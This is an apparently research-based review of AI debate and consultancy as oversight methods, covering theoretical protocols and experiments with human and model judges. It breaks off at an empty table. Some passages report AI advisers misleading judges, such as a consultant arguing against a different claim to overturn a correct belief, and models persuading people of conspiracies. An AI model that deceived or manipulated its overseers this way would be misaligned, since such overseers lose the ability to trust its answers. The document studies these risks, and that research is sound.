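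Bob can reject the 50-paper argument because the judge couldn't tell a true version from a false one without checking nearly everything. He can also reject it because deciding whether a paper is correct takes judgment. If readers get even one paper in twenty wrong, they will make about five mistakes in 99, so a majority that depends on a single paper is very weak evidence. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them changed.

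Under this rule, Alice can lose even when she is right. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, she has to find a sturdier argument, perhaps one that gives large, careful studies more weight. She has the same problem if only 49 support it and she argues that most papers don't. Losing means that Alice hasn't established her answer, and a user should not read it as a win for the opposite answer. The literature on many pro/con questions is evenly split, and in those cases it is right to report that the count of papers doesn't settle the question.

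The paper that Bob picks may be hard to assess. Alice then has to break down the claim that the paper is correct and supports the assumption into smaller claims, and so on until a human can check one directly. With d levels, each run has at least a (1/ρ)^d chance of catching a false answer. For three levels and a ρ of 4, this is 1/64, so about 290 runs give a 99 percent chance of catching Alice. Each run needs at most one human judgment, while checking everything would take 99³, or nearly a million.

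The guarantee is stronger than the prover-estimator protocol's because it holds for each individual question and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can work with substantially fewer runs if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers.

Bob hardly needs to know anything about the subject. He has to understand the structure of Alice's argument and pick at random, which a judge could nearly do alone. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take this idea further in *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubt debate's assumptions that the two AI systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They prove that a judge can question a single AI and spot-check its answers if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong ones. Their method needs the whole calculation to be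 specified at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split up her claims as the debate goes on. Still, in the example of the 99 papers, checking takes little work because the argument can withstand some errors, and the opponent contributes rather little.

### What the theorems assume about human judgment

In these proofs, the right verdict is the one the judge would have reached by checking everything. Human judgment appears as an "oracle", a black box that takes a yes/no question and returns an answer. In most of the proofs, it always gives the same answer to the same question. In the caffeine example, the answers vary, but only as answers from a fixed pool of raters would. Even when the verdict is right in this sense, debaters can still choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it, as Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

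If people are wrong about a kind of step, the oracle is wrong about it too, and even a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake. The 2023 and 2026 papers by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should help with occasional slips, but not with a prejudice most of them share.

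Questions of value fit these assumptions badly. Suppose 60 percent of raters agree that it is wrong to avoid jury duty. A debate could reliably establish that figure, but it is a fact about the raters. A different pool might say 30 percent, and each verdict would be right for its own pool. Someone who disagreed with the majority would learn what other people think but have no particular reason to change their mind. Irving and colleagues also had doubts, writing that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still be skeptical about complex moral questions, where it isn't clear that arguments can move people away from their first reactions.

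The protocol for the 99 papers also requires everyone to agree beforehand on a rule for how the sub-claims determine the answer, such as counting papers. For "Should marijuana be legalized?", the sub-claims might be that legalization would reduce arrests, increase use among adults and leave use among teenagers unchanged. People who accept all three can still weigh them differently. If the debaters chose a set of weights just to get started, and a slightly higher weight on personal freedom would reverse the result, the argument would be about as fragile as a majority of 50 papers out of 99.

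## Does debate help judges on questions with a checkable answer?

The theorems in the last section describe ideal debaters and judges who answer consistently. Experiments use students, crowdworkers and language models instead, and most use questions with an answer key. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models much less capable than those of late 2026, but their results explain why researchers disagree about what debate is good for.

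### Debates about short stories

The best-known early experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions are hard for people who skim the story, but people who read all of it agree on the answer. For a debate, researchers keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions.

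The first attempts found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer to questions about a story and support it with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had the story on their screens but only 90 seconds to decide. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone and 73.3 percent with the quotations as well. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further, which was 71.7 percent with both.

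In that experiment, neither argument responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Someone arguing for the bounty hunters had pointed out that the ship's "masters" wanted their captives unharmed, as a bounty hunter would. The opponent replied that the story had no bounty hunters. Judges were right 72.2 percent of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8 percent of the time with only the story and quotations. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

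In 2023, Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge, creating an information asymmetry in which only the debaters could see all the evidence. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn and quote up to 250 from the story, and the software marked quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges usually began with close to 50 percent confidence in either answer, since they couldn't guess the plot. They were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

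Consultants who had the wrong answer to defend fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The main cause of wrong verdicts in debates, present in 46 percent of those verdicts, was that the debater with the right answer had overlooked useful evidence.

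Accuracy alone makes consultancy look better than it was. Michael and colleagues also gave each judge a score,

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. A judge who ends up 95 percent sure of the wrong answer scores below −4. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges would have scored better by not listening to the consultant at all.

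When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent), perhaps because its unconvincing arguments revealed that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where about a third of the text it quoted had already appeared earlier in the same debate.

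*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, was the first of these studies to find a clear benefit from model debaters. They ran three-round debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model call rated most persuasive. They also used a program to check every quotation against the story. Debaters had 150 words per turn, and consultants had 300.

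Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried something similar with Claude 2 in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where the debaters never saw each other's arguments and the gain was smaller. The table shows how often the judge was right in the experiments that hid the story.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
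| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 67% | – | 73% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were, mainly by choosing each argument from a larger or smaller number of samples. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more. Among consultants, the selection helped those arguing for the wrong answer more, so the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The debate result fits the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for stories that the debaters can quote.

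Human judges were also suitably cautious in how much confidence they reported. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those. Model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict because the two answers had swapped places, and in a quarter of those cases it was more than 98 percent confident in both verdicts.

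### Finding evidence or weighing it

When the judge can't see the story, debaters can help by finding the relevant passages and by testing each other's claims about them. A higher score doesn't show which of these helped, but several results suggest that much of the gain came from finding passages.

One is the early finding that quotations helped crowdworkers and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they changed what the debaters could say. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Any prose at all gave the debater with the wrong answer a chance to explain the evidence away. (They kept the arguments anyway because bare quotations are an unnatural thing to read.)

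The gain also mostly disappeared when no text was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate itself on ten standard benchmarks, with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge. Debate beat the best simpler method on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Debate also didn't help when Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments to benefit.

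Kenton and colleagues tested this much more widely in 2024, with nine tasks and about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the last task used images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with the judge answering directly.

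| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than a direct answer | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two rows as the most informative about supervising a stronger model. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge. When the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, debate gave a small benefit to one of the two middle judges and no clear benefit to the other. On the image questions there was no clear difference.

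Even when the questions were about an article, every judge did best by reading it directly, as one would expect if debate mostly passes on parts of the text. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because training gives models a lot of practice at answering questions and very little at judging debates, so some practice at judging might help. They also found that asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or made things worse. Perhaps a weak judge that writes its own reasoning pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

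Debate can still help by finding evidence for a judge who can't read all the sources. A person who wants to know whether veganism is better for the environment can't read every study of land use, and would benefit from two debaters who each look for passages that weaken the other side's case. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study saw fewer than 200 words of the average story. But if the judge is a model that can read the sources itself, a system should first try giving it the sources, which worked better than debate in a 2024 comparison.

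The Primer's recipe withholds no information from the judge or the debaters, so Alice, Bob and a judge built from the same model would all know the same things. This was also the case in the tests where debate made no difference for GPT-4 and made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. A search step would help by adding evidence, but the judge could read the search results too.

### A fair comparison

Debate beat consultancy in nearly all of these experiments, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant gets 50 percent of the questions right, no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' model judge did only slightly better with consultancy, at 54 percent.

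Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should use a harder baseline, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Roger had in mind an adviser that might be trying to mislead people. In training, it is rewarded for being as convincing as possible. If true answers are usually easier to defend, an adviser that pursues the reward will learn to pick them. After training, the user takes the answer that the adviser picks.

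Training an adviser to persuade the judge could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge accepts a good case for the truth 55 percent of the time and a good case for a falsehood 45 percent of the time, roughly at random. A debate would then reach the right answer only slightly more often than not. But an adviser that has learned these odds would defend the truth every time, because the judge accepts it more often. The judge's random mistakes would average out during training instead of deciding the answers to individual questions.

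In a reply, Khan objected to the assumption that a lone adviser finds the truth easier to defend. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept whichever one came alone. The two arguments are easier to tell apart when the judge sees both. If so, how convincing an argument is depends on whether the judge hears the other side, and a clever adviser working alone could persuade the judge of the false answer. Roger agreed that interaction between arguments often matters, but said that when it matters enough is an empirical question.

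Another researcher, who had worked on the original experiments, defended the even split in a comment on *Open consultancy*. If an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a judge can score 90 percent by always agreeing, without supervising anything. With an even split, every point above 50 comes from the judge's ability to use the procedure. The researcher proposed comparing open consultancy with an open version of debate, where the model also chooses its answer but must defend it against an opponent.

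Kenton and colleagues ran that comparison without training the models. In open consultancy, their judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued back, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but they also rejected more right answers. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate when there was an article to quote. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

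Debate can catch more errors without being more accurate. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to 84 of 100 questions.

| | Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 14 of 16 | 77 |
| Open debate | 80% | 45% | 7 of 16 | 76 |

With an opponent, the judge accepts half as many wrong answers but also rejects eight more right ones. Someone who only wants the most accurate answer gains nothing from this, and would do better by accepting all 100 answers, 84 right and 16 wrong. Someone who uses the verdicts to train the model might prefer debate, because accepting a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' work, Roger made the related point that open consultancy is a way to find out what a model believes and can't be expected to catch the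 model's mistakes.

The fairer baseline depends on the purpose. For a system that answers users' questions, it is surely open consultancy, because nobody would build such a system around an adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also compares models trained to debate with a "double consultancy" baseline, in which the judge sees two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other.

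### Code and logic puzzles in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026 by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, addresses both problems with the earlier work by hiding nothing from the judge and using open consultancy as the baseline. Its models are from 2025 and early 2026, so they are much more capable than those in the earlier studies, though newer ones have since overtaken them.

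One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it is right. The proposer and the critic then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Unlike in Alice and Bob's debate, nobody assigns the critic a side, so it can agree with the proposer. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

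Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming tasks, whose solutions they could check with tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose solutions they could check against an exact answer. In each puzzle, a model has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

Plain accuracy would have been misleading here. One of the proposers, Qwen3.5-122B, could solve 73.7 percent of the programming tasks, so a judge that approved everything would be right almost three-quarters of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

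F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, f is the number of times it gave it wrongly, and m is the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average for the two verdicts. A judge that approved everything would get 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of only 0.42.

Debate helped in three of the five model pairs tested. The table gives macro-F1 in points out of 100. Its last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict.

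| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over open consultancy (95% interval) | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
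| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

The gains are large, the baseline is fair, and the gains don't seem to come from the extra computation. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second, independent consultant instead of a critic. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

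Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. A proposer's explanation of its own solution makes the judge more inclined to approve it, whether or not the solution is right. A critic can give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or an example that the proposed rule doesn't fit. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge didn't reject many more right ones. Opus 4.5 differed slightly in that it tended to reject too many right solutions when judging alone, and the critic mainly persuaded it to accept them.

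### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two.

First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or the judge can't learn much from it. Measured by macro-F1, the critic in the gpt-oss pair was slightly worse than a judge that saw only the solution, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better.

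Debate doesn't necessarily help the judge just because the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them, since checking is also easier for the judge. Much of the work on debate is based on the idea that checking is easier than solving. This was true for all five debater models, which solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but scored 76 to 91 percent when they checked solutions.

Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge traces the program on an empty list instead of just summarizing both views and picking one. The gpt-oss judge worked through 82 percent of the reviewed problems when it heard only a consultant, but 31 percent after a debate (last column of the table), apparently because the transcript included a critic.

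The only two pairs with a weak critic were also the only two with a lazy judge, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters. Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a well-supported hypothesis within their five pairs and "not a law established at scale". They add that the puzzles were much harder than the programming tasks, so general differences in ability may explain part of the pattern. The test could also have missed a small benefit, of up to 3 to 5 points, in the two pairs that failed.

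Still, the first condition implies that if debate helps because the critic knows more than the judge, a better judge should benefit less. They tested this for one pair by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, on the same transcripts. They also tried the original judge with a simpler prompt.

| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | Qwen3.5-122B |
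|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Solution and the proposer's defense | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The better judge did much better than the smaller judge without a critic and about the same with a critic, so the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3. The simpler prompt had a similar effect, halving the gain. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, work through an example, and find a specific input that breaks the program before rejecting it. This apparently led the smaller judge to invent faulty counterexamples, sometimes through arithmetic errors. About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from making up for a bad prompt, so 7.3 points is the safer estimate for this pair.

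Earlier studies found that, when nothing is hidden from the judge, a judge that is the same model as the debaters usually does no better after a debate than alone. The last column of the table shows a more encouraging result, a gain of about 3 points over consultancy. But a judge might gain as much from looking at the solution a second time, given how well self-correction did against peer debate.

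The third row of the table hardly changes across judges and prompts. In the three successful pairs, judges who read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so in effect they learned to recognize wrong solutions about as well as the critic did, but no better. A system could get nearly the same accuracy by letting the critic decide. The judge matters if the critic might be dishonest or if a person has to make the decision, and neither was true in this experiment.

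### One critique or a whole debate

The third and fourth rows are also nearly the same as each other, so the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A judge who read one critique did as well as one who read the full debate, and the two gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases in the successful pairs.

This agrees with the earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. Extra rounds may help when the debaters are human, perhaps because skilled people make better use of a rebuttal than the models of those years did. Michael and colleagues' judges made a quarter of their mistakes in debates they had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other.

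Rebuttals might also matter more if the critic were trying to deceive the judge, because the proposer would need a chance to respond. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study gave their actual assessments, and when they erred, they mostly missed flaws rather than making up objections. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the verdicts on finished solutions, so their result doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

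Three model calls seem to be enough to check an answer: one to produce it, one to criticize it and one to judge. The Primer's recipe uses eight calls before judging begins. On a question such as whether a vegan diet uses less land, a developer could replace most of Alice and Bob's exchange with a single critique that points to a figure the judge can look up. Elasky and colleagues suggest first testing, on questions like the ones the system will face, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge actually looks up the figure.

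## Does debate correct judges who already hold a view on a disputed claim?

People who ask whether face masks work, or whether marijuana is more harmful than tobacco, usually already have an opinion, unlike most of the judges in the last section, who had none about the alien ship or the computer program before the debate. In two experiments, people gave their verdict before and after a debate, so we can see how often debate corrects judges who were wrong and how often it misleads judges who were right.

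### Two experiments with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked judges to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

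In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The models could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, so that a model defending a false answer also had something to quote. (GPT-4o had expanded the search results into longer texts, so a model had written part of this evidence.)

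*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exoplanets, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first picked one of two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then picked one of two specific statements, in this case either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. People who think supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second.

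Each person then had one session, in which they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant. Afterward, they chose between the specific statements again. The models had no sources to cite. Across all versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

The table shows how often the judges were right before and after each session.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
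|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Science and technology, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Science and technology, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

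On the COVID-19 claims, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, and the second figure isn't statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by the same 7 points, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefited most. The advantage over consultancy differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate, and even that difference may be due to chance.

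Neither experiment quite tests whether debate can overcome a strong belief about the claim itself. Rahman and colleagues' two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so distrust of vaccines apparently had little effect on how people judged these claims. General beliefs mattered much more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where participants whose general belief was true were right about the specific statement 61.7 percent of the time before the debate, compared with 20.0 percent for those whose belief was false. But the topics were unfamiliar, and some participants may have formed their belief only when they had to choose a statement. Average confidence in the specific answer was only 58 out of 100.

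### Errors corrected and right answers lost

Accuracy can rise because judges correct more wrong answers or because they abandon fewer right ones. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate both counts.

| Experiment | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
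| Science and technology, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both experiments, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its only advantage was that judges who were already right were much less likely to change their minds. This effect was clearest among mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, who went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates but 22.9 percent of consultancies.

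One of Rahman and colleagues' transcripts shows how a consultant can talk someone out of a right answer. A skeptical judge was 75 percent confident, correctly, that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant, assigned to argue that this was false, mentioned a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou where air conditioning might have helped to spread the droplets. It then argued that air conditioning was not a "primary transmission route", though the claim didn't say it was. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The consultant conceded that they can recirculate air but repeated that poor ventilation was the main concern, and the judge became 100 percent confident that the claim was false. An opponent could have pointed out in one sentence that the consultant was arguing against a different claim.

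Debate was less successful with judges who were sure of a wrong answer. On the COVID-19 claims, it corrected 61.5 percent of the errors that judges made with a confidence of up to 40, 50.0 percent of those between 40 and 70, and 33.3 percent of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of the errors above 70, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, but this wasn't statistically significant either.

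### How strong is the evidence that debate beats one adviser?

Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably better at weighing arguments. They didn't know much more about the claims, since accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than before the consultancies. Debate did better at keeping judges from abandoning right answers, but careful people may be harder to talk out of a right answer anyway. The experiment can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of choosing better judges.

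Repeated sessions by the same judge are a smaller problem. The average judge completed 6.6 consultancies or 8.8 debates, and one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so 448 sessions provide less information than 448 separate people would. Rahman and colleagues' regression models account for this, but they report results from those models for the effect of beliefs, not for the overall gap between debate and consultancy. If one person's verdicts correlate at 0.1, the 448 debates are equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and the consultancies to about 290. Even then, a gap of 10 points would be statistically significant.

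Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each person only one session, but their groups started at different levels of accuracy. Before the sessions, the debate group was right 41.3 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the consultancy group was right 51.3 percent of the time. The debate group started lower partly because it included more people with a false general belief.

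Random switching doesn't explain the whole gain, though it can raise the accuracy of a group that starts below 50 percent. It would change equal shares of right and wrong answers, but after debates people changed 35 percent of their wrong answers and only 11 percent of their right ones. The arguments therefore seem to have moved people toward the truth, but a final accuracy of 57.6 percent among 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing.

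Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly with debate but not with consultancy. Showing that debate is better than consultancy requires comparing the two groups directly. They publish no such test for their human judges, but their figures are enough to run one. After the session, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two procedures worked equally well. Comparing people with the same general belief widens the gap from 9 to about 11 points, but it still isn't significant.

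Debate looks better when the comparison uses changes in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with a single consultant, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03 before correcting for multiple tests. But the debate group started with more errors, so it had more room to improve. The debates also contained twice as much argument, because each of the two debaters had the same 100-word limit per turn as the consultant.

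The answer key may also be wrong. In a published excerpt from the supersonic debate, the debater on the "true" side dates the ban to 1973 and Concorde's entry into commercial service to 1976. If those dates are right, there was no supersonic passenger service in 1973 for the ban to constrain, yet the statement labelled true refers to an "existing market". Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no outside experts checked them.

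The result also depends heavily on how often the consultant has to defend a wrong answer. On the COVID-19 claims, judges were right 84 percent of the time after hearing a consultant with the right answer and 37 percent after hearing one with the wrong answer. If the consultant is right with probability q, and judges respond in the same way, their expected accuracy is

0.37 + 0.47q

This reaches debate's 70 percent when q is about 0.7, so an adviser that chose the right answer more than seven times in ten would have done better than debate. Kenton and colleagues' consultants were right at least that often when they were free to choose, although on different questions.

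Dishonest advisers remain a danger, and debate makes the most sense as protection against them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments that randomly assigned a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. The median conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes, depending on the experiment.

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues had a group of people who answered twice without a debate in between. Some people would have changed their answers anyway after more thought. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of one-sided AI conversations about conspiracy theories, includes a control group who also talked with an AI, and it separately checks whether the way researchers measure belief creates some of the change. A similar control would make the before-and-after figures for debate easier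 to interpret. It would also be useful to have a comparison group who read the debaters' sources without any arguments.

### Confidence after a debate

A judge who is wrong but unsure does less harm than one who is wrong and certain. Rahman and colleagues therefore scored the judges' confidence as well as their verdicts. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

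Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the confidence in the chosen answer, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence adds 0.81, and a right one adds 0.01. A judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

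Before either procedure, judges scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent (lower is better). Debate brought their score slightly below 0.25, and consultancy raised it much further above. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they reported more than 80 percent confidence.

The scores are based on reading people's confidence as a probability, which some people probably didn't intend. One judge called a claim true with a confidence of 20. As a probability, that would mean an 80 percent chance that the claim was false, so the judge presumably meant "true, but I'm not sure".

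Carro and colleagues found a similar difference. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were also right more often. In a combined group of human judges, 74.0 percent of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61.3 percent of all verdicts. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 percent, and just 28 percent of verdicts met it.

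That is much less reassuring than the 94 percent that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached at the same threshold of 75. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, while Carro and colleagues' judges had to rely on what the debaters said had happened.

### Does a correction carry over to related questions?

If a debate persuades someone that supersonic passenger aircraft existed, that person should also do better on other questions about such aircraft. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people. After the debate about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

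Accuracy was 58.4 percent among people who answered a new question, almost the same as the 57.6 percent among people who answered the question they had just read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers. The evidence is weak, because 58.4 percent isn't significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

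Both debaters had to base their arguments on the general belief behind their side, so the debate about the 1970s was partly about whether supersonic aircraft had ever worked. Anyone who learned from it that Concorde carried passengers could work out the answer about the accident. But on a question such as "Should marijuana be legalized?", a judge who changes their mind about arrests has no similar reason to change it about teenage use.

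### Model judges with an assigned belief

If models could replace people as judges, systems could run far more debates. Researchers usually give a model judge an existing view by stating it in the prompt. Carro and colleagues ran their debates with eight model judges, with and without an assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false general belief |
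|---|---|---|
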